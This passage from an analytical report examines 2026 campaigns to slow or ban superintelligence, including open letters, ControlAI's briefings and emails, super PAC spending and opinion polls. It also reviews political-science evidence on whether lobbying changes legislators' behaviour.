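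Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the institute testified to legislators in Ottawa less than four months later, and Tegmark spoke at Bernie Sanders's closed briefing in September 2026. The day before that briefing, Sanders and Bannon headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Lobbyists can mention Bannon to Republicans and Sanders to Democrats. Sanders's bill goes further than the letter because it would ban superintelligence permanently, regardless of what scientists or the public came to think.

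FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members also wrote an open letter that week, urging their leaders to respond to the summer's "warning shots" before "true catastrophes occur". OpenAI had used the phrase "warning shots" about its own breach of Hugging Face.

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that breach. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signatories asked Washington to work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated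 AI research. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the letter was skilfully drafted because it separated preparing to act from acting, and avoided the word "pause" and any mention of extinction. He would have preferred more explicit language but doubts the same people would have signed a stronger text.

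The letter was also less of a staff revolt than it looked. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Legislators should therefore read it partly as a corporate position, though it commits no company to anything. It still helps them, because a company whose chief scientist has signed it cannot easily call the danger imaginary. In October, Adam Schiff made nearly the same argument about competition when he called for federal oversight. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the pace of development, though it is unclear whether its sponsors got the idea from the letter.

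Amodei signed the request for preparation and the one-sentence statement that proposed no policy, but not the call for a prohibition. Campaigners drafting a letter have to decide how much of their request to drop to get signatures from people like him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could kill everyone. The broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he seems to have given up money by leaving. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

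A resignation that involves personal sacrifice is useful to lobbyists because opponents can't easily dismiss it as marketing. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since other people with the same access to Anthropic's models chose to stay, and some of them presumably think the risk is small or that they can reduce it from inside.

According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), warnings from Anthropic's current and former employees prompted Amodei to write *We Must Pace the Frontier* that month. The timing fits, but Amodei had already signed a letter about pacing in July.

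### Emails from constituents

ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people and gives them tools for writing to their representatives. It reports that its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and estimates that the emails alone produced between 5 and 10 signatories for its statement, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. In the face-to-face briefings, about half of the parliamentarians who were not already supporters signed.

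Peers have no constituents, so only about 78 of the 125 signatories could have responded to a voter. Emails alone would then account for something like 6 to 13 per cent of these elected members. Emails cost ControlAI very little, so even a low yield may be worthwhile.

The estimate of 5 to 10 is weak. ControlAI made it, and nobody has published a comparison between members who received emails and similar members who did not. The true effect could be larger, because the estimate counts only members persuaded by emails alone and leaves out any who accepted a meeting because a constituent had written and then signed after the briefing. It could also be smaller, if some of the members ControlAI credits to emails were influenced by a colleague's name on the list or by newspaper coverage.

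The number of emails is also hard to interpret, because it is a minimum and some of the messages probably went to members who had already signed or to ministers, who would be unlikely to sign a statement pressing their own government. If subscribers had spread 10,000 emails evenly across the 650 members of the House of Commons, each would have received about 15, which is not many for an office that may get hundreds of messages a week. A few constituencies with keen subscribers may have produced most of the effect. ControlAI could measure the emails' effect fairly easily by asking subscribers in a randomly chosen half of the constituencies to write a month before the others.

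### PauseAI's protests and lobbying days

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, combines this kind of contact with street protests. In June 2025 its supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They accused the company of breaking a promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing enough information about safety tests. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. *Time* reported that PauseAI had organised the letter.

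The protest involved only a few dozen people, so it could hardly have made an MP worry about the next election. But it gave the group a specific broken promise to talk about. Parliamentarians could sign the letter without taking any view on superintelligence, which probably made it easier to collect 60 signatures.

On a lobbying day, volunteers meet their own representatives or, in Washington, usually the representatives' aides. A constituent has a better claim to an appointment than a professional from elsewhere, and an aide will normally note what a voter wants. But volunteers know less than ControlAI's advisers and may each ask for something slightly different, so campaigners such as Torres prepare a single page for them to leave behind.

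### The super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports light national rules in place of state laws. It has separate arms for Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission). Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports stricter regulation.

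The table's figures for money raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money raised |
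| Raised before the final weeks | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Several of these figures come from the networks themselves. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the $125 million is Leading the Future's own total for all its parts, while its main committee reported only $50.3 million in direct donations for 2025. One part is a non-profit that can run advertisements on AI policy without naming its donors.

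#### The Bores primary

The largest contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

The losing side spent almost twice as much, so it is hard to argue that money decided the race. But the spending against Bores could still have discouraged legislators elsewhere, who might have noticed only that he had regulated AI and lost. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

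The victory cost the network donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

#### The general election

Both networks spent mostly on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described by HR NEWS. The Intercept attributed this to public hostility to data centres and AI.

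Leading the Future's better win rate, 85 per cent against 59, means very little because many of its candidates had safe seats. It did much worse when it took risks. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Senator Darline Graham also lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

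Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. It also backed Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who both lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* summarises TechCrunch's figures). Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so none of the groups can show that its money changed a result there.

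The candidates did not always adopt their supporters' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. According to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also helped Jay Obernolte in his primary. A few weeks later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits. Supporting him makes sense for donors whose priority is to override state laws.

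Access to these members may still be worth the money, since preventing a law takes far fewer votes than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reporters that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending. He may be right about members from competitive seats, but members with safe seats have more to fear from a well-funded primary opponent.

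### What the public fears

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but the amount depended heavily on the question. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, one third of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62 per cent). The last of these is close to passive loss of control.

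The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a more dramatic headline figure, with 73 per cent concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure combines the 38 per cent who were "very concerned" with the 35 per cent who were "somewhat concerned". The "very concerned" share is close to the one third in the ABC poll. When Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents doing so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents.

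The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Campaigners will want to quote this figure, but hardly anyone would say they wanted AI out of control, and the question included no trade-off. Quinnipiac's question did include one, and 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

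People are more divided on questions about pace. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, a Politico poll reported by The Blaze, and a CNBC poll reported in UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Public First, which conducted the Politico poll, is a London research company, not the super PAC network.

| Poll (2026) | What people could choose | Result |
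|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Politico, September | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Four options, including stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | Stop 30%, slow down 47% |
| CNBC, October (registered voters) | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | Pause 52%, continue 32% |

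Fewer people chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll than chose to pause in the other two, partly because Quinnipiac also offered the milder option of slowing down. A CBS News/YouGov survey found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). Many people apparently want the country both to slow down and to stay ahead, and many members of Congress say roughly the same. None of the options in the table is a ban on only superintelligence, so ControlAI cannot cite these majorities as support for its own policy.

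### Data centres and the midterm vote

Worry about AI does not necessarily decide how people vote. Nearly three quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But voters answering that question did not have to weigh AI against other issues. In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), voters chose their most important issue from a list, and the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

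The figure campaigners are most likely to cite comes from NBC's exit poll, but sources differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 56 per cent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the issue as "AI and data centers". With the second wording, nobody can tell how many voters had AI itself in mind. The 56 per cent is also well below the nine in ten who told CBS that corruption was a major factor.

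Voters were hostile to data centres. They approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, although trackers count the measures differently. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed construction in their own communities. Asked for reasons in their own words, respondents most often cited environmental damage (28 per cent of answers), followed by quality of life (15 per cent). Utility bills came up in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, and they may not have been thinking about loss of control.

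Voters' concerns about data centres and about AI are related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Fear of AI may make people dislike data centres, or a noisy building and a higher electricity bill may make them dislike AI. A lobbyist can fairly tell a new member that voters distrust the industry, but it would be misleading to present the ballot measures as votes against superintelligence.

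### Where the campaigns conflict

Campaigners who want to slow AI down and those who want to prohibit superintelligence often cite the same signatories and polls, although ControlAI rejects slowing down as a half-measure. Supporters of slowing down can reply that a ban would need most of the same tools, since a government that can't monitor large training runs or inspect a laboratory couldn't enforce either policy. The two camps therefore have a good reason to work together on monitoring, though they would still have to argue later about what should happen when a company reaches the limit.

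The disagreement between campaigns on present harms and campaigns on extinction is harder to settle because it concerns which issues to raise with voters. ControlAI stays out of the fight over data centres, and so gives up an alliance with the people who have just won nearly every local vote. Its argument is reasonable because a company can build in another state, and a town that has stopped one project may lose interest in AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI takes the opposite approach. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods, and their anger about energy prices.

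In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who beat Nida Allam in a Democratic primary. Foushee has promised rules on chatbots, transparency and technical standards. Allam comes from the same progressive wing as Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence. Supporters of their bill might reasonably wonder whether the Public First network, which gets half its money from Anthropic, will ever help elect the candidates most likely to vote for it.

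Some politicians use both messages. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He turned the executives' warnings into a complaint about the rich, which does not require him to support a pause, a ban or any other particular law.

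## How far lobbying can be shown to change laws

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of its bills on loss of control, and the British government still opposed a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners can point to speeches, amendments and bills, but it is hard to tell how many would have happened without the campaigning. Political scientists have studied this problem on other issues for decades and have found less evidence of lobbyists' power than most people would expect.

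### Why attribution is hard

Lobbyists mostly approach legislators who already agree with them. If a group briefs ten sympathetic members and eight later support its bill, all eight might have done so anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that selective targeting can also hide a real effect. If donors give mainly to legislators whose support is doubtful, those legislators may still be less supportive than safe allies who received nothing, so the donations can appear ineffective even where they worked.

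ControlAI partly avoided this problem in Britain by writing to as many parliamentarians as it could, but members still chose whether to accept a meeting.

Lobbying also acts alongside other causes. A member of Congress who introduced a bill in September 2026 might have met a lobbyist, read about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, heard about the Hugging Face breach and seen polls before a midterm election. The member may not know which of these mattered most.

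Campaigns usually report their own successes. ControlAI's count of speeches, for example, could include some that members had planned before their briefings. The comparison with eight other British campaigns measured how fast the campaigns gathered supporters, so it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish who lobbied on it. They used data from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which record the position each organisation takes on a bill, unlike US federal filings.

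### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Researchers who study only famous political fights get an untypical picture of lobbying. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by taking a random sample of the issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government. In a lecture on the project, Baumgartner (2008) counted 98 issues, 214 sides (sets of people and organisations with the same policy goal) and 2,221 important advocates. The team followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, according to a review from Cato, a libertarian think tank.

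About 60 per cent of the campaigns studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. This should encourage the specialist safety groups, since Meta alone spends at least fifty times as much on lobbying as the AI Policy Network.

However, the researchers doubted that money mattered so little, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether it is worth contacting legislators. Rich groups on opposite sides may cancel each other out, and rich and poor groups often work together. Both happen on AI, where Nvidia and Anthropic oppose each other over chip exports. Also, when a campaign fails to change policy, anyone who preferred the existing policy has won, so an AI company that wants no federal safety rules can benefit from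 a high failure rate.

About 40 per cent of the advocates were government officials. Outside lobbyists often had allies inside the government, so even when policy changed, it would be hard to tell who had caused the change.

### Donors and access

Kalla and Broockman avoided the selection problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, and randomly picked one from each group. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two offices received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead.

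| Most senior person offered | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing the visitors as donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting but a large difference to whom they met. The size of the effect is uncertain because the second row compares three offices with eight, although a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. The email did not say that anyone had given money to the representative being contacted. A donor who has given a member a large sum can presumably expect at least as much attention.

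The experiment measured access, which is only a first step towards a law. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, but that is too few to show much. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that donors had better access to American municipal governments. However, they tested freedom of information requests, which officials are legally required to answer, whereas members of Congress have no legal duty to grant meetings.

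### Emails and phone calls

Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran two experiments on messages from constituents. The first was in New Hampshire, with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020), Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups and directed the coalition's email campaign at only one. The emails significantly increased support in two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives* puts the increase at 20 percentage points, after an average of about three emails per legislator.

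The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, when a health group was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill and connected those willing to their legislator's office. Each of the 148 legislators was assigned to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) found that legislators assigned any calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Among those legislators, the number of calls made no detectable difference.

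These are large effects from very little effort, and random assignment makes them more credible than any campaign's own account. But both bills were fairly obscure, and Bergan (2015) expects smaller effects on prominent issues that divide the parties. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, while members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages (plausible range 810,000 to 17 million). That estimate is mostly extrapolated from the two state experiments.

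If ControlAI's British supporters spread their emails evenly, each MP received about 15, close to the smallest number of calls in Michigan. Superintelligence was an obscure subject in Parliament in 2025, so the emails may have had more effect than ControlAI's low estimate implies. Such emails have probably become less effective since the summer of 2026, because MPs now hear about AI from many other people.

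### Briefings with a control group

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists, one of which closely resembled ControlAI's briefings. In a southern state in 2016, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature briefed members in their offices about bills to help veterans. The researchers chose 24 legislators at random for him to brief, then chose four of sixteen bills for him to discuss with each. He met 22 of the 24 legislators.

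If the lobbyist studied by Camp and colleagues had kept records like ControlAI's, he could have reported 13 cosponsorships from 96 legislator-bill pairs, a success rate of 13.5 per cent. The rate in the control group was 16.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated the effect of his lobbying at minus 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true effect could therefore have been between about minus 5 and plus 3 points.

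About half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed signed its statement afterwards, but without a control group it is impossible to say how many would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the text. Some would have, because about 45 of its first 125 signatories seem to have signed without a meeting or before one.

In the same experiment, a non-partisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills, but by chance the staffer had more of the popular bills. The adjusted effect was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is not statistically significant. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators may trust staff more than outside advocates. An earlier experiment with the same staffer supports this, but the new result is too uncertain to confirm it.

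The other three experiments took place in a northern state between 2016 and 2018, with about 200 legislators in each. A college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association emailed legislators about higher education funding and asked them to express support on Twitter. Fewer than 4 per cent did so in any group, and in the last experiment nobody did. This was a weak test, since even legislators who agreed with the lobbyists had little reason to tweet about a budget item.

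In all four experiments, the lobbying also took place after others had written the bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding which subjects to take up and what a bill should contain. Most of the legislators also heard from the lobbyist only once or twice, whereas professional lobbyists usually say their influence comes from long relationships.

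### Helping allies do more

Hall and Deardorff (2006) propose in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists subsidise allied legislators by giving them research, political intelligence and labour. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds.

Their argument is that a legislator has to put in effort to influence policy, for example by drafting amendments and winning over colleagues. She cares about several policies but lacks the time and staff to pursue them all. If a lobbyist does part of the work on one of them, she can achieve more on that policy for the same effort, so she will probably do more about it even though her opinion has not changed. In economic terms, the lobbyist has increased her budget.

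The theory explains why legislators give so much time to research groups and charities that have neither money nor votes to offer. Vote-buying explains this poorly, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study which found that farm groups bought votes with extra donations of only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, which means the votes were almost free. In a study of trade lobbying, Serlin and You (2026) also write that a large body of evidence conflicts with the idea that lobbying is an exchange of favours.

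ControlAI's later work in Britain fits the theory well. The group helped Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt with speeches and gave Alex Sobel a complete bill, which an MP with a handful of staff could hardly have produced alone. ControlAI therefore influenced what Sobel proposed, even if he was worried about superintelligence before he met anyone from the group.

The theory fits the first round of briefings less well, because ControlAI was trying to persuade strangers of a danger that most had never considered. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion happens, but only under fairly uncommon conditions. Those conditions seem likely to hold for a new subject on which the parties have no settled position. If so, ControlAI had to persuade its first allies before it could help them.

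A lobbyist who helps an ally write a better bill may change what legislators vote on without changing how any of them vote. A study of votes alone would miss most of this influence.

### Before and after July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, so comparing legislation before and after that date can serve as a rough test. The table lists the main legislative steps in each period.

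| Date | Legislative step | Known connection to lobbying or earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal propose federal testing of frontier models | Both had worked on AI safeguards since 2023; the AI Policy Network lobbied on the bill |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | A Canadian committee hears witnesses on superintelligence | Three had connections to ControlAI |
| January 2026 | The House of Lords holds two debates on superintelligence | ControlAI helped with speeches |
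| Spring 2026 | Sobel tables an amendment on emergency shutdown | ControlAI worked on it with him |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft with compulsory audits | Trahan credited the Mythos model's hacking abilities |
| **16 July 2026** | **Hugging Face discloses the breach** | |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | It grew out of their June draft |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | ControlAI supplied the draft |
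| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce a ban in Congress | None established |
| 30 September | Hawley holds his "Rogue AI" hearing | Witnesses came from METR and Apollo Research |
| October | The British government seeks powers to inspect AI developers | None established |
| 2–3 December | The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act appear | It is unclear which groups helped |

The disclosures could not have caused anything in the upper half of the table, so some legislators were willing to act on loss of control before any public incident of this kind. In Britain, two of the peers also said that ControlAI helped them. This is the best evidence that safety lobbying has affected a national legislature.

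The evidence doesn't show that lobbying was the only cause. Fairfax opened his speech with a warning from the head of MI5, and Labour had already promised to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The earlier steps were also modest. They included debates without a vote, an amendment that MPs probably never voted on, and a testing programme meant mainly to gather information. The bills to ban superintelligence came after July.

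One explanation is that lobbying and earlier work had prepared legislators to act quickly. The FRONTIER Act appeared a week after the disclosure, which was possible only because a draft already existed. Sobel introduced his bill less than eight weeks after the disclosure, and work on such a long and detailed text had almost certainly started before July. Hawley had been working on the subject for three years.

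The other explanation is that the incidents were enough to prompt action without lobbying. Adam Schiff and Sara Jacobs both cited the breaches when they argued for their bills. Within weeks of learning about the Medicare breach, the Australian government was considering compulsory incident reporting and a committee was questioning OpenAI, though there was little public sign of a briefing campaign. Australia is an imperfect comparison because the Medicare breach hit its own government, while the Hugging Face breach did not hit the US or British government.

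The incidents may have determined when legislators acted, while lobbying influenced which remedy they chose. Australian politicians, dealing with a late disclosure, mostly discussed reporting, whereas bills to ban superintelligence appeared in London and Washington, where campaigners had been asking for a ban. This is only a hypothesis, since the countries differ in many other ways and no safety group is known to have written the Sanders–Casar bill.

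The order of events is not enough to establish that lobbying caused a member's action, because ControlAI has been briefing British parliamentarians continuously since 2024, and almost anything a briefed member does will come after a briefing. If Sobel's bill needed both ControlAI's draft and the publicity from the breach, dividing the credit between them would also make no sense.

### What evidence would decide

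Researchers could compare briefed and unbriefed members before and after July 2026. They would need the share of each group that did something about loss of control in public, such as asking a question, making a speech or sponsoring a bill. Let B₁ and B₂ be the shares of briefed members who did so in the six months before and after the disclosure, and U₁ and U₂ the same shares for unbriefed members. The extra response among briefed members is then:

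(B₂ − B₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Suppose the share rose from 10 to 30 per cent among briefed members and from 2 to 12 per cent among the others. The rise would be 10 points larger among briefed members, which would support the idea that briefings prepared them to respond. If the share had risen by the same amount in both groups, the incidents alone would probably have been enough to cause the rise.

Members who accept a meeting about extinction may react more strongly to an AI incident whether or not they have been briefed. A fairer study would compare members who met ControlAI shortly before 16 July with members who had agreed to a meeting by then but had it later. Researchers could also check whether the two groups had been equally active in earlier months. Members talk to each other, so some of those not yet briefed would have heard the arguments second-hand, and the comparison would understate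 the effect of the briefings.

Speeches and questions that nobody requested would be better evidence of lobbying's influence than signatures on a letter. More than 70 parliamentarians signed the September letter supporting Sobel's bill. By February, ControlAI had held introductory briefings with about 108 Westminster members or their staff, covering 7 to 8 per cent of the two Houses. If briefings were unrelated to signing, only five or six of the signatories should come from that group. A much higher number would still be weak evidence that the briefings led members to sign if the organisers had mostly asked people they already knew.

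ControlAI has the meeting dates needed for this study in Britain. In Canada, an outsider might be able to do the study without ControlAI's help, because registered lobbyists there must name the members of Parliament they arrange to speak with. For individual bills, dated documents could be enough. If an office that introduced a bill in the autumn already had a safety group's draft or memo in June, that would be good evidence of preparation.

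A randomised trial would be more reliable for future campaigns. Suppose 5 per cent of unbriefed members would act within six months and a briefing raised this to 15 per cent. Researchers would need about 140 members in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But if they randomised the invitations and only a third of members accepted, they would need about 870 in each group, more people in total than sit in both Houses of Parliament. It would be better to randomise who went first after members had agreed to meet.

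Congress would be the best place to test the effect of briefings. ControlAI says that with $50 million a year it could brief every member within three to six months. If it chose the order at random, the offices still waiting would serve as a control group, at almost no extra cost. Somebody outside ControlAI should record the results and count every office assigned an early briefing as part of the early group, even if it later cancels.
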